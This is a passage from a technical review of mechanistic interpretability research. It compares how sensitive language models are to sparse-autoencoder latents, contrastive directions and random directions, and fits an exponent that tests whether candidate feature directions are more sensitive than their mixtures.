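In every combination the experimenters showed, the contrastive direction changed the late layer at a much smaller rotation angle than the decoder and random directions did. The decoder directions mostly behaved like the random ones. The ordering stayed the same when the experimenters added the directions instead of rotating, measured KL divergence or cosine distance, or perturbed Gemma at layer 8. In Qwen, rotating English activations by about 20 degrees toward Mandarin made roughly 80% of the output tokens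 Mandarin, so the contrastive direction changed the intended behavior as well as the late activations.

As in GPT-2, decoder directions have about the same effect here as realistic random directions, though in GPT-2 the match varied with L0. The contrastive result is evidence that some directions have a much larger effect, so the test can detect strong directions.

The choice of latents matters here too, because rotating toward a latent that is already highly active resembles doubling it, the weaker of Lindsey's two changes. But the results were similar with latents drawn at random from the dictionary, and with latents that respond to the opposite class, such as Mandarin latents applied to English text. The last comparison is the fairest, because both kinds of direction then add something that belongs to the target class and is largely missing from the starting point.

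Even so, the dictionary might represent Mandarin well but spread it over several latents. Suppose the model switches language once the activation's component along a direction c reaches 34% of its length, which takes a rotation of 20 degrees along c itself. If c is an equal sum of m perpendicular decoder directions, each has a cosine of 1/√m with c, and the angle θ needed along just one of them satisfies

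$$\frac{\sin\theta}{\sqrt{m}} = \sin 20^\circ$$

The required angle is 43 degrees with four latents, and no angle is large enough with nine. A contrastive direction can therefore be far more effective than any latent it contains. Rotating toward the combination of latents that best approximates the contrastive direction would show whether the dictionary lacks that direction or only splits it across several latents.

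The result is good evidence that individual latents are not the units in which these models respond to language, programming language or gender. It is weaker evidence about other concepts, because the three contrasts tested are broad and likely to affect many of the words that follow, whereas a typical latent may represent something much narrower.

### Swapping decoder directions between latents

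Another approach keeps the latents' activations and replaces their decoder directions. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, did this with a dictionary of 16,384 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They scored each latent by

$$s_i = E\left[\,\lvert f_i(x)\; g\cdot d_i\rvert\,\right]$$

where f_i(x) is the latent's activation, d_i is its decoder direction and g is the gradient of a KL divergence with respect to the residual stream. The score estimates, to first order, how much the latent contributes to the output when it is active. Unlike the earlier tests, it does not use a fixed perturbation size, so a latent can score highly because it fires strongly, because its direction is sensitive, or both.

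Sarkar and Deka set a threshold that 2% of the latents in the trained dictionary pass. They then changed one part of the autoencoder at a time and counted how many latents passed the same threshold.

| Encoder | Decoder | Latents above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | 328 |
| Trained | Random | 225 |
| Trained | Trained, but shuffled among the latents | 170 |
| Random | Trained | 3,040 |

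Replacing the trained decoder directions with random ones lowered the count by only 31%. Most of the count therefore does not depend on the trained directions, because latents that fire strongly pass the threshold even with random directions.

Shuffling the trained decoder's directions among its latents cut the count by 48%, more than replacing them with random directions did. If the trained directions were unusually sensitive in every context, shuffling should have done less harm than replacing them, because the shuffled decoder contains exactly the same directions. The match between a latent and its direction seems to matter more than any general sensitivity of the dictionary's directions. This makes sense if later layers use information about, say, chemistry mainly in texts about chemistry, where the chemistry latents are active.

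The lengths of the random vectors make the comparison uncertain. Sarkar and Deka describe the random decoder as orthonormal, but 16,384 vectors can't all be perpendicular in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The matrix can have orthonormal columns, but then the decoder vectors have a typical length of √(2,304/16,384), or 0.375. If Sarkar and Deka didn't rescale them to length 1, their control understates the effect of random directions, and the gap between the random and shuffled decoders should be even wider.

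The random encoder made nearly all of the latents fire, and the number above the threshold rose ninefold without any change to the decoder. Such a count therefore provides little information about decoder directions. Sarkar and Deka conclude that the main function of a trained encoder is to keep latents off.

The score also only partly predicts the effects of larger perturbations. Across a sample of 1,000 latents, its rank correlation with the effect of exact activation patching was 0.84. Its correlation with the effect of setting latents to zero, the kind of change Lindsey made, was only 0.36. The four counts are therefore evidence about local sensitivity in the contexts where latents are active, not about how much a large change to a latent can alter the model's output.

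### Testing a chosen latent against other latents

Researchers who want to change a specific behavior usually pick a latent, then need to know whether it is unusual. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined this while trying to stop models from revealing personal information. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on invented medical notes containing names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. They trained sparse autoencoders at three layers of each model and, for each kind of information, selected the latent that most reduced the probability of the memorized text.

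They intervened by subtracting twice the latent's contribution, which changes its activation from z to −z. For comparison, they applied perturbations of the same length at the same tokens along isotropic random directions and, in three cases, also along the decoder directions of 20 other latents from the same dictionary. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the patient's name for those three cases.

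| Model and layer | Selected latent | Isotropic random | Other latents with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | −2.81 | −7.52 | 20 of 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | 14 of 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | 0 of 20 |

The middle row shows why the second control is necessary. The selected latent had more than twice the effect of isotropic directions, but most of the other latents had even larger effects. The comparison with isotropic directions therefore doesn't show that the selected latent is specific to names. At that layer, decoder directions generally seem to have large effects, as they do in GPT-2 small.

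In Gemma, the selected latent had the smallest effect of all the directions tried, an exception to the rule that decoder directions have more effect than isotropic noise. Perhaps every perturbation of that length does so much damage that the direction hardly matters for suppressing the name, or perhaps reversing this latent is one of the less disruptive ways to perturb the model. The intervention lowered the model's accuracy on medical and general knowledge tests by 12 to 34 percentage points, so general damage is probably part of the explanation. In the last row, by contrast, random directions had almost no effect and accuracy changed by at most one percentage point.

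Of the 36 combinations of model, layer and kind of information, 17 seemed successful when Lee and colleagues looked only at the log-probability. Only one, the Llama latent in the last row, also moved the memorized text well down the model's ranking and beat isotropic directions at least fivefold on both measures. So a single latent can have a strong and specific effect, but selecting latents by their effect on one measure rarely finds one that does.

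A second test in the same work is weaker evidence against the latents than it seems. It measures the log-probability of a memorized value after removing a latent and after a matched random perturbation, then subtracts from each the log-probability of that value in a text that contains a different one. The two differences were within a factor of two of each other for 146 of 150 latents, but both include the full effect of changing the text. Suppose changing the text lowers the log-probability by 2.5, removing the latent lowers it by 0.5, and the random perturbation lowers it by 0.01. The differences are then 2.0 and 2.49, a ratio of 0.8, so the test classes the latent as indistinguishable from random even though removing it had 50 times the effect of the random perturbation.

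### Several latents at once

Differences between decoder and random directions may be easier to find in the kind of change they cause than in its size. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) steers Qwen3-1.7B in its main experiments along three latents associated with philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder. The perturbations were very large, rotating the activations by about 50 degrees and making them about 50% longer at every token.

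At that size, pushing against the philosophy latent and pushing along a random isotropic direction each reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary to 65% of normal. Pushing against all three latents at once, with roughly the same total length, reduced it to 56%. By this general measure of damage, the model is barely more sensitive to the decoder directions than to a random one.

The three latents together did produce a distinctive failure, in which the model kept the format of a recipe or a set of instructions but filled it with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 outputs, against 6 of 2,400 for random directions and 1 of 90 for the philosophy latent alone. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then tried five other sets of three latents, matched for total length and for the angles between their directions. None of the 360 resulting outputs showed the failure, though all five sets produced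 more repetitive or broken text than the original three.

The matched sets are a far better control than the isotropic directions because they rule out that any three decoder directions would have done the same. They also show that the original set was not the most harmful overall. A search for sensitive directions that ranked the sets only by how much text they broke would have put the original set last.

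The contrast was larger in Gemma-2-2B, where adding three latents together broke 58% of the outputs on ordinary tasks, compared with 1.7% for isotropic directions of the same length. But the Gemma experiment had no covariance-matched directions or other sets of latents for comparison, so the contrast could again be due to isotropic noise being an easy baseline to beat.

A latent's effect can also vary greatly with the size of the perturbation. In their sweep over perturbation sizes, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen varied the AI-disclaimer latent in Qwen from strong suppression to strong amplification. The share of answers with a disclaimer rose from 3% at the stronger negative setting to 73% at the weaker one and 88% with no perturbation, then fell to 34% and 0% at the two positive settings. Amplifying a latent that seems to stand for disclaimers therefore removed them. At the weaker positive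 setting, the model often replaced them with talk of contemplation, though only 12 of 96 answers were free of repetition. A single sensitivity score for this latent would hide how its effect changes in kind as the perturbation grows.

### Latents that track the input and latents that change the output

A latent can be a reliable sign of something in the text but have little effect on what the model writes next. Arad and colleagues (2025) gave every latent an input score, for how well it matches the text that activates it, and an output score, for how well it promotes the tokens associated with it. They found that the two scores are rarely high for the same latent, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen note, and that discarding latents with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective.

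A few very sensitive latents can be hidden in an average, which weakens any conclusion drawn from the average latent. If 95 of a dictionary's 100 latents have an effect of 0.1 and the other five have an effect of 4, the mean is 0.295. If covariance-matched directions all have an effect of 0.3, comparing means would suggest that the latents are no more sensitive than this baseline, although five of them are about 13 times as sensitive. A more useful comparison would report the share of latents whose effect exceeds that of, say, 95% of the covariance-matched directions. That share should be about 5% if the latents are no different from the baseline.

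Sarkar and Deka's scores suggest that real dictionaries are about as uneven as this. They computed the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

which equals the number of latents if all scores are the same, and 1 if a single latent has all of the score. It was about 280, in dictionaries with at least 16,384 latents. Part of this unevenness comes from how often and how strongly latents fire, so it probably overstates the differences in sensitivity between directions of equal length.

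Enlarging the dictionary makes a random sample of latents even less representative. Sarkar and Deka compared dictionaries of 16,384 and about a million latents with the same L0. The number of latents that fired regularly rose from 15,973 to 249,566, but the share of these that scored above their threshold fell from 2.1% (328) to 0.6% (1,427). Two experiments that draw latents at random from dictionaries of different sizes could get different results for this reason alone.

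Knowing which texts activate a latent is not enough to tell how much it influences the output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two latents that both respond to the word "green" and seem to promote green-related words. They come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the outputs of feed-forward blocks at several layers. When the researchers asked the model for the color of grass, suppressing the first latent changed the answer to red, but suppressing the second left the answer unchanged. Suppressing the second did change the answer when they asked for the hexadecimal color code for green, so its influence depended on the prompt.

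The researchers tried to predict such differences from each latent's strongest connections to later latents. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, only one of which could change the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents in each group. A score of 0 means the right latent always ranked first, and random guessing would average 0.5. The model scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 with the connections added. The improvement is modest and ten groups are few, but the result suggests that part of a latent's influence can be predicted from the network's weights without perturbing the latent.

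### Building sensitivity into the dictionary

If ordinary training finds many latents that hardly affect the output, an obvious remedy is to train the dictionary on gradients as well as activations. *Circuits Updates* (2024) includes a proposal of this kind from Anthropic. Its reasoning is that a feature represents something about the input but also acts on the output, and that both roles should be sparse. The proposed loss adds two terms to the usual ones:

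$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i\lvert f_i\rvert + \alpha\sum_i\lvert f_i\; g\cdot d_i\rvert + \beta\,\lvert (x-\hat{x})\cdot g\rvert$$

Here g is the gradient of the language model's loss. The third term trains the autoencoder so that a few influential latents account for the output. The fourth penalizes reconstruction errors that would change the loss. In a brief trial on a one-layer transformer, the resulting latents seemed about as good as ordinary ones.

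Neither new term directly rewards sensitive decoder directions. The third term penalizes a large f_i(g·d_i), which Sarkar and Deka use as a sign of influence. It can concentrate the total influence in fewer latents, but only because the other terms stop it from removing that influence altogether.

Later in 2024, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues built a gradient-aware dictionary. They started from a type of autoencoder that keeps only the k largest latents for each activation, and used gradients to help choose which k to keep. If one latent has an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.1, and another has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 1, an ordinary autoencoder would rank the first higher. But the second has the larger first-order effect, which is the activation times the gradient (2, compared with 0.5). The selected latents are the ones that training improves, so this should gradually shift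 the dictionary toward directions that the later layers use.

They reported that reconstructions from these dictionaries preserved the model's performance better, and found some evidence that the latents were, on average, more effective for steering in arbitrary contexts. The steering result bears more directly on sensitive directions. It contrasts with the weak directions of end-to-end dictionaries, which also take the output into account during training. This may be because end-to-end training evaluates the reconstruction as a whole, so individual directions can include insensitive components, while gradient-based selection favors individual latents with a large effect. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of dictionary at matched lengths against covariance-matched directions.

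Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues later trained on only the high-gain part of the activations, with little benefit for probes in most settings. Other methods leave the dictionary unchanged and look for influential latents after training, using output scores or downstream connections. A proposal from the contrastive comparison is to include a term in the training loss for the response to finite perturbations. This could reward directions that look insensitive at the center of a plateau but reach its edge within a short distance.

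Training for sensitivity would also make the sensitivity test less informative. An ordinary autoencoder's training never uses the later layers, so the test provides independent evidence when one of the learned directions turns out to be sensitive. If the training loss rewards large effects, a high score shows only that the optimization worked, possibly by finding directions that no real text would produce, as MELBO sometimes does. Such a dictionary would need a test that its training did not optimize for, such as whether its latents have predictable effects on new prompts.

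## Are candidate feature directions more sensitive than their mixtures?

The candidate feature directions tested so far are slightly more sensitive than their mixtures. If a model uses certain directions as features, a push along one of them should change its output more than a push of the same size split between two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found this pattern in six language models. A push along an equal mixture of two contrastive directions typically has to be about 5% larger than a push along either direction alone to have the same effect.

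### Why computing in superposition calls for error correction

Suppose a later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. The result should be 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, but in superposition every other active feature adds a little interference. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this interference is typically about √(k/n) for k active features in n dimensions, which is 0.16 for 20 active features in 768 dimensions. A threshold at 0.5 would give a false positive for about one in a thousand absent features, so a model with 10,000 features would have about ten false positives at every token.

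Li and colleagues calculate how many dimensions a layer needs to compute the logical AND of every pair of features without error. For 20 active features out of 10,000, their formula gives roughly 2,700 dimensions, far fewer than the number of features. The formula is exact only in the limit of very large numbers. Their model also gives every AND its own output unit, so the results are no longer in superposition.

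*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed how a network could keep the results in superposition and continue computing with them. In this construction, each neuron receives a random subset of the features and responds only if at least two of them are active. The next layer reads "A and B" by averaging the neurons connected to both A and B. Other features interfere with this average, and the resulting error could grow exponentially over many layers. If each layer increased the error by 50%, an error of 0.01 would reach 0.58 after ten layers.

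Their solution is to insert an error-correction layer after each layer of computation. This layer works in three steps:

1. It reads every feature from the activation, interference included.
2. It writes each reading onto a random set of neurons, with random signs.
3. It rounds the total at each neuron to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2.

The rounding function is a staircase that is flat within a third of each whole number, so it removes any error smaller than a third. With these layers, a network of width d can handle about d^1.5 features at each step, ignoring logarithmic factors, and can continue for very many steps. For a width of 1,000, that is about 30,000 features. Adler and Shavit prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing m features takes at least about √m neurons for a broad class of problems, so a network of width d could not support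 many more than d² features. Both d^1.5 and d² are far below the exponential number of features that a layer could store without computing anything.

These results concern networks designed by hand, not ones that learned from text. Hänni and colleagues assume that features are either on or off and that few are on at once. They show that error correction solves the problem of growing interference, but not that every network computing in superposition must use it. They consider the activation plateaus in GPT-2 small only weak evidence for error correction.

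Their definition of a successful network requires the output to be correct whenever every feature's reading is within some tolerance of its true value. This gives a more specific prediction about the shape of a plateau. If the tolerance is 0.3, a push along one feature stays within it up to a length of 0.3. A push along an equal mixture of two perpendicular features can reach 0.42, because each reading changes by only 71% of the push's length. In 768 dimensions with 10,000 features, an isotropic random direction typically has a component of at most 0.145 along any feature, so a push along it can reach about 2.1.

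The definition also allows the output to stay the same outside this region. But a push of length 1 along a feature turns that feature fully on, so the output has to change, whereas it need not change after a push in a random direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this selective damping "feature-specific error correction".

### The mixture test

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran their main test on Gemma-2-9B. They rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 in 30 short snippets of web text and measured how far the activation moved at the second-to-last layer. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which the median of these 30 distances crosses a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the weaker direction's largest response, so that both directions would reach it.

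To mix two directions, they first made them perpendicular to the activation and to each other, then combined them:

$$d(\varphi) = \cos\varphi\; d_1 + \sin\varphi\; d_2$$

This is the first direction at φ = 0, the second at 90 degrees and an equal mixture of the two at 45 degrees. Making two similar directions perpendicular would distort them, so the test used only the 318 pairs with a cosine below 0.1. These pairs came from 33 contrastive directions, which covered 14 concepts (such as tense and wealth), 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages.

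The mixtures had sensible effects on what the model wrote. After the words "The other day I met someone who", a rotation toward poverty made the model describe a person with no money for food, and a rotation toward female made it describe a girl with earrings. A rotation toward a mixture of the two made it describe a homeless woman.

The next step was to model the response to a perturbation v as

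$$R(v) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\lvert f_i\cdot v\rvert^{p}\Big)$$

where each fᵢ is a feature direction, wᵢ is its sensitivity and F converts the sum into a distance. The exponent p describes how the contributions of different features combine. It does not describe how steeply the response rises with the size of the push, because F absorbs that.

The exponent p could exceed 2 if, for example, later layers had one neuron per feature and each neuron cubed its input. The squared distance that the neurons' outputs move would then be the sum of (fᵢ·v)⁶, so p would be 6. If each neuron instead passed on its input unchanged, the squared distance would be the sum of (fᵢ·v)², and p would be 2. Cubing shrinks small inputs far more than large ones, so a push split between two features loses much of its effect.

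If only the two directions in the mixture matter, the plateau breaks where

$$x^p+y^p=1, \qquad x=\frac{\sin\alpha(\varphi)}{\sin\alpha_1}\,\cos\varphi, \qquad y=\frac{\sin\alpha(\varphi)}{\sin\alpha_2}\,\sin\varphi$$

Here α(φ) is the breaking angle of the mixture, and α₁ and α₂ are those of the two pure directions. This equation describes a superellipse. In these rescaled coordinates, the curve is a circle when p is 2 and approaches a square as p grows. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the breaking angle at many values of φ and chose the p that fitted best. For the wealth and gender directions, the best fit was p = 2.40, and the measured points lay 1.2% from the curve on average.

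For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the equation simplifies to

$$\frac{\sin\alpha_{\text{mix}}}{\sin\alpha_{\text{pure}}} = 2^{\,1/2-1/p}$$

The table shows what this means if each pure direction breaks the plateau at 20 degrees.

| Exponent p | Increase in the sine | Breaking angle of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 20.0° |
| 2.4 | 6% | 21.2° |
| 3 | 12% | 22.6° |
| 6 | 26% | 25.5° |
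| No upper limit | 41% | 28.9° |

In the last row, each feature has its own independent threshold, as in the tolerance example. An exponent of 2.4 is much closer to the value for no preference than to the value in that row.

### Why a Jacobian cannot find this pattern

When p is 2, the sum in the response model is a quadratic form:

$$\sum_i w_i\,(f_i\cdot v)^2 = v^\top A\,v, \qquad A=\sum_i w_i f_i f_i^\top$$

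In n dimensions, the matrix A has at most n nonzero eigenvalues, however many features contribute to it, so it cannot make more than n directions stand out from the directions around them. For example, if three equally sensitive features lie in a plane, 60 degrees apart, the only quadratic form with the same value on all three has that value in every direction. A direction halfway between two features is then as sensitive as the features. If the features differ in sensitivity, some mixture of the stronger ones will be more sensitive than the weakest feature.

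A larger exponent removes this limit, but features may still be less sensitive than their mixtures. With p = 3 and equal weights, the sum for the three features is 1.25 along a feature and 1.30 halfway between two, so the mixture is slightly more sensitive. With p = 6, the sum is 1.03 along a feature and 0.84 halfway between two, so the feature is more sensitive. The exponent needs to be high when features overlap this much, but it can be lower when they are nearly perpendicular.

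The local sensitivity measures dᵀJᵀJd and dᵀGd are quadratic forms in d whatever the model has learned, and so are their averages over contexts. They can therefore rank directions, but they cannot show that each direction in a large overlapping set is more sensitive than its mixtures with the others. Showing that requires finite perturbations. A model could still be sensitive to different features in different contexts, because each context has its own Jacobian.

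For a single pair of directions, a quadratic response can also look like one with a higher exponent. Suppose each direction has a response of 1, and let b be their cross term, d₁ᵀAd₂. An equal mixture then has a response of 1 + b. If b is −0.11, the mixture has to go 6% further than either direction alone to break the plateau, just as it would with an exponent of 2.4. If b is positive, the mixture breaks the plateau sooner than either direction.

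Over many pairs, these effects should roughly cancel in the median but may not in the mean. If we estimate exponents from the equal mixture alone, cross terms of 0.2 and −0.2 give 1.58 and 2.95, which average 2.27. A mean above 2 is therefore weaker evidence than a median above 2.

### Results for six kinds of direction

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted exponents for pairs of each kind of direction in Gemma-2-9B. The last column is the value of the formula for an equal mixture at the mean exponent.

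| Direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p | Extra push for a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| Most active SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

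The evidence is clearest for contrastive directions, whose interval lies well above those of all three baselines. Their median is also well above 2, so a few extreme pairs cannot explain the result.

The MELBO interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps those of all three baselines. MELBO's search method may also raise its exponent, because it looks for peaks of sensitivity. On any uneven response surface, peaks tend to be more sensitive than the mixtures between them, whether or not they are features.

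The sparse autoencoder result comes from one dictionary of about 16,000 latents at one layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used the 33 latents that were most active on 10,000 snippets of web text. These are about 0.2% of the dictionary and probably not typical of it, so the exponent for an ordinary latent could be quite different.

The random baselines provide little evidence about the model's features, because a mixture of two isotropic random directions is another isotropic random direction. On average, the mixture must break the plateau at about the same angle as the originals, whatever features the model has. Nearly the same is true of the random differences, since each is close to a draw from a normal distribution. An exponent near 2 was therefore almost certain for these baselines, though it does show that the method has little built-in bias. Principal components are a better control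 because their mixtures need not resemble them.

A stricter control would use the contrastive directions themselves. It would take two equally sensitive directions, d₁ and d₂, and treat their mixtures d₁ + d₂ and d₁ − d₂ as if they were the pure directions. Mixing these equally gives back d₁ or d₂. If the true exponent is 2.4, the fitted exponent should fall to about 1.7, whereas a quadratic response with a cross term would give exactly 2. Because both tests use the same plane, differences in covariance or prompt style could not explain such a drop.

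The contrastive result also held in five other models: Llama-3.1-8B, Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen3-1.7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim varied the layers, the token position, the source of the text and the threshold. They also tried adding the directions instead of rotating toward them, and measured cosine distance and KL divergence instead of Euclidean distance. Across all these variations, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 and the median between 2.11 and 2.50. This is strong evidence that the pattern is not specific to one model or one measure of effect. The evidence does not cover decoder directions, which they tested only in Gemma.

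### Rotating away from the candidates

If contrastive directions are close to features, moving away from them should lower the exponent. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took 40 contrastive pairs and gradually rotated both directions in each pair toward random directions. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

The endpoint was again nearly certain, since the pairs had become random by then. The steady fall is more informative because it shows that the directions around a contrastive direction usually have lower exponents. But random turns sample typical neighbors, so they could all miss a more accurate version of the same feature nearby.

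### A toy model with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried the method on a small network whose features they knew. They adapted the network from Vaintrob's *A tale of three theories* (2026). Its input is a long list of zeros with two ones, plus random noise, and it must remove the noise. The network has fewer hidden neurons than inputs, so the hidden layer must use superposition.

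Each hidden neuron applies the function tanh³, which suppresses small inputs. An input of 1 gives 0.44 and an input of 0.1 gives 0.001, so a tenfold difference in input becomes about a 450-fold difference in output. Nearly all the correct values are zero, so a network that always returned zeros would have a low plain squared error. The loss therefore gives extra weight to the two active features.

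Vaintrob trained the network's weights, whereas Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim drew sparse random weights and tuned only two numbers, the scales of the hidden layer's input and of the final output. They used 1,024 hidden neurons and 4, 8 or 16 features per neuron. The median exponent for the true features was between 3 and 3.4, and it was highest with 16 features per neuron. Turning the directions toward random ones lowered it to 2.

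In the toy model, the exponent was between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 with the true features. The contrastive directions in language models could therefore also be approximations of the model's features, in which case the features themselves would have a higher exponent. However, the toy model has a different architecture and activation function, so we cannot use its values to estimate how accurate the contrastive directions are.

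In one example with 8,192 features, pushes along two true features broke the plateau at lengths of about 4.1 and 4.3. An equal mixture of the two broke it at 4.70, and random directions typically broke it at 5.93. An active feature in this network has a size of only 1, so the test measures the response to perturbations about four times as large as the signals that the network was tuned to clean.

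In this example, the exponent summarizes how two features combine, but it greatly underestimates the network's response to pushes spread over thousands of them. The fit for a pair of features gave an exponent of 2.91. If the same formula held for all 8,192 features with equal weights, a random direction would need a length of about 15 to break the plateau, but it needs only 5.93.

Another limitation is that the toy features are exactly perpendicular where the perturbation enters, and only the hidden layer is in superposition, so the fit can ignore all the other features. In a language model's residual stream, each of the other features has only a small component along the push, but their combined effect may be large. For example, suppose there are 10,000 equally sensitive features with random directions in 768 dimensions, and the true exponent is 3. With only two features, an equal mixture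 would have to go 12% further than a pure direction. The combined effect of the other 9,998 reduces this to about 6%, close to the value for contrastive directions. This is another reason the exponent for the model's actual features could be higher than the fitted one.

### Why weak directions can have a high exponent

The exponent of 2.28 for decoder directions is compatible with the finding that, in the same model, they were usually no more sensitive than realistic random directions. The fit divides each direction's effect by its own sensitivity, through sin α₁ and sin α₂, so it compares a mixture only with the directions that make it up.

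Suppose two decoder directions and two random directions all break the plateau at 40 degrees, so their absolute sensitivity is the same. If the exponent is 2.28 for the decoder directions and 2 for the random ones, the mixture of decoder directions breaks the plateau at about 42 degrees, while the mixture of random directions breaks it at 40. Conversely, if the response is quadratic, the top two right singular vectors of the Jacobian can be far more sensitive than the other singular vectors and still have an exponent of exactly 2.

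Feature-specific error correction predicts that features will be more sensitive than both generic directions and mixtures of features. Contrastive directions pass both tests. Decoder directions are more sensitive than their mixtures but mostly not more sensitive than generic directions, which would make sense if each latent only partly lines up with a feature. In the example with 10,000 features, a perturbation along a random direction needs to be only 33% larger than one along a perfect feature direction to have the same effect. If the candidate direction instead has a cosine of 0.8 to the feature, the difference falls to about 19%, which would be easy to miss.

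### Other explanations for the exponent

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that an exponent above 2 shows that the model treats the candidate directions preferentially, even if plateaus are only a general robustness from training. They concede that their results would also be broadly consistent with a different interpretation, in which layers return activations to a curved surface of realistic values.

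A high exponent does not require superposition either. In the example of neurons that cube their inputs, p is 6 even if there are only ten features in a space of 768 dimensions. Any network that applies a separate threshold to each concept could produce the same pattern. The quadratic limit is relevant to superposition because a network with more privileged directions than dimensions cannot have p = 2. But the experiment tested 33 contrastive directions in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, so it did not show that the model has more privileged directions than dimensions.

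Where the push ends may also matter. Rotating toward Mandarin produces activations like those from Mandarin text, but rotating toward an equal mixture of Mandarin and Haskell may produce activations the model has never encountered. If the later layers respond more readily to familiar activations, the mixture would need a longer push. Wealth and gender offer slight evidence against this explanation, because they often occur together in ordinary text and yet their exponent of 2.40 is close to the contrastive mean. A better test would compare many pairs that often occur together with many that rarely do.

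### Searching for directions with a high exponent

If features have a high exponent p, an optimizer could in principle find them by searching for directions that maximize p, without labeled prompts or a dictionary. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this in preliminary experiments and found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. They tentatively concluded that an exponent above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

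Cross terms could cause a search for pairs of directions with high exponents to pick the wrong pairs. Suppose the response is purely quadratic, with a strength of 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The directions d₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and d₂ = (−0.71, 0.71) both have a response of 5, while their equal mixture is (0, 1), which has a response of 1. Reaching the same response therefore takes a step 2.24 times as long along the mixture as along either direction. No exponent allows a ratio this large, so the fit would return its maximum value. The search would pick this pair even though the response has no privileged directions beyond its two eigenvectors. Requiring a high exponent for both d₁ + d₂ and d₁ − d₂ would exclude the pair, because d₁ − d₂ lies along the first coordinate, which is the most sensitive direction. The toy model would be a good test of the search, since its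 true features are known.
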